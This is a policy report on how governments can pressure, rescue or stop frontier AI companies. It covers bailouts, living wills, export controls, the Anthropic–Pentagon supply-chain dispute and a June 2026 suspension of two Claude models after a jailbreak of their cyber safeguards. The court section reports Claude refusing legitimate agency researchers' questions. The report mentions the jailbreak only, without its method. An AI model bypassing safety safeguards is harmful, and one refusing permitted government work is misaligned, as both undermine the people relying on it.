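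Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this problem "charity hazard". He is mainly concerned with disasters caused by AI, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, rather than with companies that run out of money. He argues that companies will count on government help if a disaster would be large enough to force an emergency response and the government considers the industry essential to the economy or national security. He thinks the first condition is met, given experts' warnings, and the second is becoming more likely.

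A government might help a company without bailing it out, by paying for the emergency response, compensating victims or offering the company favourable loans and contracts. Trout found that the companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill seem to have received little help of this kind, though they did rely on the government's emergency services.

Trout also points out that a disaster could bring a backlash instead of a rescue, as happened to the nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The more likely a backlash is, the less companies can count on help. A company whose model had just caused a disaster might therefore get less help than one that had run out of money, and public anger would make it easier for a minister to stop the model. But that anger would come only after the harm, and until then a minister still has to weigh a visible financial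 loss against a danger that many voters doubt.

As one remedy, Trout suggests requiring frontier companies to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. The insurer would then have reason to demand safer practices. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. He estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion. That could help with some accidents but would do little for a company unable to meet hundreds of billions in compute commitments.

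### OpenAI's remark about a federal backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested in a Wall Street Journal interview that the federal government could provide a backstop for investment in AI infrastructure. A backstop is a government promise to cover losses or guarantee debts if private money fails. According to the Open Markets Institute, she cited AI's importance to the economy and the need to stay ahead of China.

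A loan guarantee is valuable even if the borrower never defaults. If it cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9% to 5%, the borrower would save $4 billion a year, and taxpayers would take on the risk of default without necessarily receiving anything in return. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called Friar's suggestion an "escape plan" for an industry that had promised too much.

Friar retracted the remark after the outcry. Altman also backed away from the idea, and Sacks ruled out a bailout. Sacks's warning about a recession came only weeks later. The Open Markets Institute sees the two episodes as the quiet beginning of a campaign for a bailout, but Sacks could just as well have been arguing for faster permits and lighter regulation. Either way, he made his promise not to bail out AI companies harder to believe, because a government that expects a recession if AI investment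 falls has a reason to stop it from falling.

Leicht argues that the affair made a bailout less likely, because it alerted critics and put the administration on record against one. The administration might keep to that position if one company failed in an otherwise healthy market. A market-wide crash would put it under much more pressure to intervene, and a later administration might not feel bound by that position.

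AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* claims that the bailout has already begun. It lists direct government investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, government purchases of AI and help with sales abroad. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and most of this help went to an industry that was attracting record investment, so "subsidy" is the more accurate word. The subsidies still encourage companies to build more, which could make a later collapse more expensive.

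### Public shareholdings

Several proposals in 2026 would have made the public a shareholder in AI companies. According to a hostile opinion column, *AI Billionaires Want You to Save Them When They Need a Bailout* (Hightower, 2026), Altman urged the federal government to create a "public wealth fund" through which citizens could invest in AI, and President Trump said that letting the public buy into technology booms would "make them rich". Schneier and Sanders report other proposals for the government to seize shares for a national fund or to pay citizens a dividend from the companies' revenue.

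One reasonable argument for a public stake in the AI industry is that if taxpayers will have to rescue it in a crisis, they should receive some of its profits in good times, much as an insurer collects premiums. Citizens who lost work to AI would also own part of the industry that replaced them.

But the government would then own shares in companies it regulates. Suppose it held 5% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's valuation in its November fundraising. The stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If an order to withdraw a model cut the company's value by 20%, the government would lose $12.5 billion. Private investors would otherwise have borne that loss, so the stake would raise the decision-maker's cost of stopping the model (*D*) without changing the cost to society (*S*).

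The US government already has a financial interest in successful companies because it taxes their profits. A shareholding would make that interest more visible, since newspapers could report the same day how a shutdown order had affected its value. If a public fund held the shares and paid citizens an annual dividend, a shutdown could also reduce a payment that voters expected.

A government could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to an independent fund and keeping the fund's managers away from the regulator. It could also give up its votes, as Amazon has done with its stake in Anthropic. That would stop politicians from running the company through its board, but the state would still lose money when the share price fell.

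### Rescue, nationalisation or failure

The case for a rescue is strongest when a sound company runs short of cash during a general panic. The government could lend to it at a high interest rate, take valuable assets as security and get its money back when markets recover. If the alternative were a fire sale that also ruined the company's suppliers, the loan might save money even for people who had never used AI. The US has rescued industrial companies as well as banks. Leicht cites the 1971 rescue of Lockheed, which the government needed for defence, and the 2008 and 2009 rescues of carmakers, which employed many people in politically important Michigan.

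Leicht doubts that OpenAI would qualify on either ground. It has few employees, and most are in California, where a presidential candidate has little to gain. Its strategic value depends on people believing that AI will continue to advance and spread, and a crash bad enough to require a bailout would weaken that belief. AI is also unpopular, so a politician who rescued the industry would lose votes.

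In his Open Markets Institute report, Scherer opposes a bailout even in a severe crash. He argues that the industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that a technology company's collapse would spread less than a bank's, and that bailouts encourage the reckless behaviour that leads to the next crisis. He would use other policies to deal with the consequences of a crash.

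Yet Scherer warns in *The AI bubble could burst*, a newspaper article he co-wrote, that the bubble could do more economic harm than the 2008 crisis. The two positions are compatible if most of the harm comes from falling share prices and investment, which a bailout of OpenAI would not necessarily reverse. In that case, money for households would do more good than money for lenders. But the worse the crash he warns of, the harder it is to be confident that losses would not spread through the banks.

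Others expect private buyers to absorb most of what a failed company left behind. Leicht notes that much of the planned spending was for data centres that hadn't been built and chips that hadn't shipped. Other businesses could use the existing data centres and the engineers could find new jobs, so the country would lose few real assets even though investors would lose a great deal. Leicht made this argument about OpenAI around the end of 2025. It gets weaker as the equipment arrives, because finished data centres need new users, while planned ones can be cancelled.

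Schneier and Sanders want the state to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail, and to split each company in two. A national laboratory would do the research, while local or regional public utilities would run the computing and charge users regulated prices. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs, but Schneier and Sanders give no example of a government taking over a company of this size.

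The timing of a takeover would largely determine its cost. Schneier and Sanders put federal research spending at about $200 billion a year. If the government took over Anthropic with all its contracts, the payments due in the first year would equal more than a third of that amount. If it waited until a bankruptcy court had cancelled the contracts Anthropic could not afford, taxpayers would pay far less and suppliers would bear more of the loss. Schneier and Sanders would also cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels, which would save money but could drive away the people who make the laboratories worth owning.

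Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy research at Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, told Hendrix (2026) that lawmakers should write their response before a crash. A government with a plan is less likely to treat a rescue as its only option.

### Keeping the models running under new owners

Bank regulators now require the largest banks to have resolution plans, often called living wills, which set out how to wind up or restructure a failing bank while its essential services continue. These plans make a government's refusal to rescue a bank more believable, because the bank can fail without cutting off its customers.

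AI companies may be easier to resolve than banks. A bankruptcy court could let Anthropic keep serving customers while the company looked for a buyer. US law would allow it to drop unwanted contracts, and the suppliers could then claim damages alongside its other creditors. The buyer would take over the weights, the customer contracts, enough of the leased chips to run the service, and the staff who operate it. If the buyer kept the same technical interface, customers' software would keep working.

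A buyer would have good reason to keep the models online, because Anthropic's revenue far exceeds the cost of serving its customers. A company that fails because it spent too much on research and future capacity may still have a profitable service to sell. That would be less likely if it failed because customers had left.

The practical obstacles mostly concern speed. UA.News reports that Anthropic's models run on four families of chips, coordinated by the company's own software. A buyer would therefore need the engineers who maintain that software, and they could leave within weeks. A hurried sale might also let thieves copy the model weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the obvious buyers because they already supply the computing power and resell Claude, but a sale to any of them would leave the industry with fewer independent companies.

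A living will could deal with some of this in advance. It might name essential staff and pay them to stay, require suppliers to keep chips running for a fixed period after a bankruptcy, and set aside money to pay for them. Serving Anthropic's customers for six months at the early-2026 rate would cost $2.4 billion, less than 2% of the cash the company held in September. However, serving costs have probably risen since early 2026, and staff and security would add to the total.

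Two proposals would borrow more of the banking rules. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests designating some developers as "Systemically Important AI Institutions" if their failure or compromise would seriously affect the wider AI sector. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also favour obligations that increase with a company's systemic importance, modelled on the rules for global banks.

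Mehta's system would score each model by multiplying its training compute by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. For example, two models might each use 100 units of compute and score 0.8 for autonomy. The one that can affect half as many systems and users as the most widely deployed model would score 40, and the one that can affect a twentieth as many would score 4. The higher-scoring model would need more testing, more frequent audits and tighter limits on its access to tools. Mehta would begin with a voluntary trial covering only the models that companies use internally.

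These requirements address safety rather than finances, so unlike the capital that banks hold to absorb losses, they would not help a bankrupt company pay its creditors. An AI company with a perfect testing record could still default on its leases. Designation could also backfire, because lenders may conclude that the government will never let a systemically important company fail, and lend to it at lower interest rates. Mehta notes that US rules on designating systemically important financial companies have changed with politics. They were tightened in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly loosen them.

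Mehta adapts the living will for AI companies as a plan for retiring models and shutting them down in an emergency. A bank's living will does almost the opposite. When an AI company runs out of money, users need its models to stay online under a new owner. But the authorities need to take a dangerous model offline even if the company is thriving, and a plan that guarantees uninterrupted service would make that harder.

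Selling a dangerous model in bankruptcy could make it harder to control. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, which limits its sales. A bankruptcy court tries to raise as much money as it can for creditors, and the highest bidder might be one that plans to drop that restriction. A resolution plan would therefore have to bind any buyer to the same safeguards, which would reduce what creditors get for the model.

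## What a government can do to an AI company on its territory

Serving a model over the internet still takes buildings, electricity and staff. Most of Anthropic's are in the United States, within reach of American courts and police. Nobody could secretly run a data centre as large as the one Anthropic rents from SpaceX in Memphis, which has more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

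If Anthropic lost a court case and went on serving a banned model, a judge could fine it daily and jail its managers for contempt. Courts could also order banks to freeze its accounts and data center owners to cut off its computing power. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, which would end the company's legal existence. Officials rarely need such measures, because a company with this much to lose generally obeys an order it cannot overturn.

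This power is weaker once copies of a technology have left the country. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. A government can much more easily stop a company that keeps its weights secret, because the company controls nearly all the copies.

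### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

Large investments can weaken a company in its dealings with the state. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" between multinational companies and the countries where they invest. Before a company digs a mine, the country needs its money and offers good terms. Once the mine is running, the company cannot take it away, and the government can raise taxes or impose new conditions, which is another form of hold-up.

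Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and then earns $2 billion a year, after running costs, for eight years. Ignoring interest, the company would build it only if it expected to pay less than $0.75 billion a year in tax, because it needs $1.25 billion a year to recover the construction cost. Once the data centre is running, the company would keep it open at any tax below $2 billion a year. It would even comply with a safety rule that cost $1.9 billion a year rather than close, although it would then never recover the construction cost.

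The state cannot demand as much if the company can take assets with it when it leaves. If the chips could be sold for $4 billion abroad, the company would leave once the tax passed $1.5 billion a year.

Vernon's argument fits AI badly in some respects. A copper mine produces for decades, but AI chips become outdated within years and have to be replaced, so a government that imposes harsh terms on existing data centres may lose the next ones. Employees can resign and work in another country. Model weights are even more mobile, since a company can copy them across a border in hours.

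But weights are useless without chips to run them on, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The United States can also forbid companies to move weights abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded that rule four months later, but the underlying law still allows such controls. Under them, an American company that wanted to relocate would need the government's permission to take its weights, which are its main asset.

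Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so someone else usually owns the buildings, which cannot be moved. But when Anthropic cannot cancel a contract, it is in nearly the same position as an owner, because it would owe the rent even if it left. Its SpaceX agreements are more flexible. IBTimes UK reports that they could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but that the right to cancel them begins in early 2027.

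*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from sunk capital, arguing that investors have bet on speed and cannot take back what they have already built, so they will not let the companies slow down. This is compatible with Vernon's argument, because heavy investment gives a company more reason to fight an order through lobbying and the courts but leaves it less able to escape if it loses.

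### Powers to stop a product

A government may want a company to stop offering a product, to supply one, or to change its behaviour without being ordered to. Stopping a product is the easiest of these to enforce, because anyone can check whether a model is offline.

Export controls are the quickest way for the US government to act against an AI company. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreign nationals. It can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter stating that a given export needs a licence. The June 2026 letter worked within hours. The Act exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company challenging one has to argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. Lawyers disagree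 about whether remote use of a model counts as an export.

Emergency economic powers are almost as fast. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use it to cut off an AI company's foreign customers or investors, but it is poorly suited to a danger that arises at home. The Act also exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, and another judge blocked restrictions on the messaging app WeChat on free-speech grounds. An AI company would probably argue that its model's answers are information too.

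The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) works much more slowly, and its investigations usually take months or years. It can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, and in 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This test is close to asking whether *H*, the harm avoided by stopping, exceeds *S*, the cost to society. But the FTC can count only harm to consumers, which may exclude some of the gravest dangers.

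State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, and OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A judge can order a temporary halt within weeks if the evidence is strong, but a full case takes far longer. Federal law can also override state law. Attorneys general have more influence when a company needs their consent. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure only after it accepted conditions on safety and on control by its nonprofit parent.

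The government can stop buying from a company almost at once, provided it follows contracting rules and isn't punishing the company for its opinions. It can go further by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which limits contractors' use of its products in government work. Officials can impose this designation within days, and the company may need months to overturn it.

Property claims are a weaker defence against an order to stop. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but a company that has to stop selling a model still owns the weights. Claims about unfair procedure are more promising. In a case brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a security risk. A company that wins such a claim gets time and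 a hearing, but the government can then issue the order again.

### Compelling a company to supply a service

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. A company has a few weeks to accept or reject an order, and wrongly refusing one is a crime. The government used the Act for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

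It is less clear that the government could use the Act to make an AI company remove restrictions from its product. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. The government could reply that those terms are negotiable, because Anthropic wrote special ones for the military. If Anthropic had to retrain the model, it could also claim that the government was forcing it to create speech. The Supreme Court has not decided how far free-speech protection extends to AI models.

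Taking over the company would be harder still. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress, even though the army depended on steel.

Compelled work is also hard to supervise. Officials can tell whether a model is offline, but they can't easily tell whether reluctant engineers are doing their best, and the engineers can resign. A government that relies on a company for better models therefore has less power over it than one that wants to shut it down.

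### Persuasion and the White House accord

Governments can also get companies to agree to things that no law requires. Broadband Breakfast describes a voluntary testing programme for AI models that the National Security Agency runs under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that some leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

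On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Voluntary agreements are quick because nobody has to pass a law or win a case. They also depend on what companies expect to happen if they refuse. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance of an order that would cost it $3 billion, and that signing would remove that risk. It should sign if complying would cost less than $600 million. An auditor costs far less, but withdrawing a best-selling model would probably cost more. The June letter presumably raised every frontier company's estimate of the risk, which may have made the accord easier to negotiate.

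In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that government officials may not threaten private businesses to punish or suppress someone's speech. That limit became important in the government's dispute with Anthropic.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop these limits and accept "all lawful uses".

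The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to serve it without restrictions.

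Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

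On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft and said they were "very close". They never reached a deal, and Anthropic challenged the designations in California and Washington.

The Pentagon's main argument was that soldiers could die if Claude refused an instruction during an operation, and that commanders could not base plans on a supplier that reserved the right to object. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael has also pointed out that many of the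 military's suppliers make weapons, so a ban on weapons work would affect them too.

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to interfere with an operation and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. It also said it had no way to do what the Pentagon feared, because once it had delivered a model to military systems, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and the usage limits existed only in the contract.

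The Pentagon had better reasons to replace Claude in weapons systems than to cut Anthropic off so widely. Its reliability argument does not obviously apply to a housing agency that uses Claude for office work. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it rejected from Anthropic, although the exact wording may allow the military to do more.

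### Two rulings on the same record

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that was considering the second designation, refused in April to suspend it, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

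| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk, as the law defines it | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Main reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless error |
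| Status in November 2026 | Blocked | In force |

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same facts about the government's motives. Lin relied on officials' statements, such as Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance", and on Michael's friendly email a day after the designation. She also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

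The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to what the model might do. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Lin had found that this agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. One bad experience with the commercial version is weak evidence about a military version, but it shows that a model's training can interfere with legitimate government work.

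The ruling makes the designation a stronger tool against American companies. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* says the government could use it against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this creates uncertainty for contractors.

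Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small sample.

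The designation has not settled the original disagreement. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had listed its shares the day before, and they were already falling when he spoke. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the timing.

The military had come to depend on Claude and needed time to replace it. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers the following month. On that schedule, the switch would take about seven months. The Pentagon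 could keep using Claude during that time, which it could not have done if the model had been too dangerous to run.

### Why lost government sales were a small part of the pressure

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to its S-1. Spread evenly over two years, the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company can easily give up a customer of that size, and Anthropic did so rather than drop its two restrictions.

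The government could do far more damage through other companies. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Some of these customers may have been using the uncertainty to bargain. Even $3 billion in lost sales would have been about 6% of the roughly $50 billion in revenue Anthropic was on course to earn in 2026.

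Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic could have been fatal to the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all do business with the military, supply much of Anthropic's computing power and, as resellers, bring in nearly half its revenue. Read literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But the government conceded in court that no law authorised it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department also said the Section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work.

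The designation that remains in force is narrower. Mondaq advises contractors that they do not have to remove Anthropic's products unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly with this designation in place, so the company can evidently withstand it. Anthropic still warned in its prospectus that hostile government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation with customers and investors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

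Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct through the power to harm it. By that standard, the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic had failed by November 2026, because the Pentagon had harmed the company without getting the terms it wanted. Anthropic complied immediately with the June letter. It could refuse a customer's terms and sue, but ignoring a licence requirement would have exposed the company and its managers to criminal penalties.

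### Home states and foreign states

The June letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States. Because Anthropic could not quickly identify them, it switched off the models for everyone. Foreign governments have no comparable power over an American company. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, for example, did not affect users elsewhere. A foreign regulator can fine a company's local subsidiary or seize its local assets, but it cannot send police to a data centre in the United States.

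The European Union has the most explicit power to remove a foreign company's model from its market. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company may offer binding commitments instead.

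If the company refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the limit would be about $138 million in 2026, based on its 2025 revenue. It would rise to about $1.5 billion in 2027 if revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matched the third. Complying could easily cost more than the fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales were in the EU, a share made up for illustration, withdrawing all its models there would cost about $1.1 billion a month in revenue. A company that cared only about money might therefore prefer a single fine to a long withdrawal, although defying the Commission would invite further penalties and drive away European business customers.

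The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. The Commission does not appear to have publicly ordered the withdrawal of a model so far. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The EU's power is untested by that standard, while the United States used its own in June. The European procedure is also slower, since an evaluation and a dialogue would probably take months. That gives companies more protection against arbitrary orders but makes the power less useful in an emergency.

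A foreign state can do more if it hosts an essential supplier. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and could slow an American company's growth by withholding them. But that would not switch off models already running on chips in the United States.

China has the same kind of power over its own developers. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries relying on Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American orders could lose access to future versions if China restricted their release. Those countries could still run any models they had already downloaded.

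Using this power gives other countries a reason to seek alternatives. After the June letter, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with the American satellite navigation system GPS. The United States could deny the signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Before ordering a worldwide stop, a US official therefore has to consider the immediate disruption as well as American companies' future sales and the influence that comes with them.

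Most countries would find it much harder to build a frontier model than to help fund a satellite system. The cost of developing a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country that caught up would have to keep spending more to stay level. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states run open-weight models on their own hardware and negotiate guaranteed access to the best foreign ones.

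## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

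Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that three days later, on Friday 12 June, the Trump administration told Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or take both models off the market. A source close to the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. By 10 pm Anthropic had switched off both models worldwide.

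Both models stayed off for 18 full days. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reports. The department lifted the controls on both on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

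US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately. Checking individual logins would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that businesses build models into their own tools and automated agents. When a bank's software sends Claude a request, the person behind it could be of any nationality, and Anthropic may see only the bank's account. To serve only Americans, Anthropic would also have needed thousands of business customers to check their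 own staff.

The company's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its most capable widely available model until three days earlier. Customers could therefore still use the model most of them had been using the week before.

### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

The dispute began when Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. They told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

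Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but could not establish whether the request prompted the tests. Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

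Amazon supplied the information that led to the suspension, although it is a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. Under the entanglement argument, such a partner should have protected the company. But Jassy may not have expected the government to go so far, so the episode is only weak evidence that Amazon would knowingly put safety ahead of its investment.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

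Anthropic said the finding was narrow. In its statement on the night of the order, it complained that the letter contained no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It had found that other public models could uncover the same minor flaws. After two weeks of further tests, Anthropic said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It said that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the most worrying result.

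Those tests are the best published evidence on the danger, but Anthropic ran them and wanted the suspension lifted. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not determine the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

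Officials could have accepted Anthropic's test results and still been worried. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a broad jailbreak. If outsiders had found a small gap within days of the launch, a larger one might follow. An administration official told Axios that other models were a lesser risk because none exceeded the capability level of Mythos. That would explain why the government did not restrict GPT-5.5, even if that model could do everything in Amazon's report.

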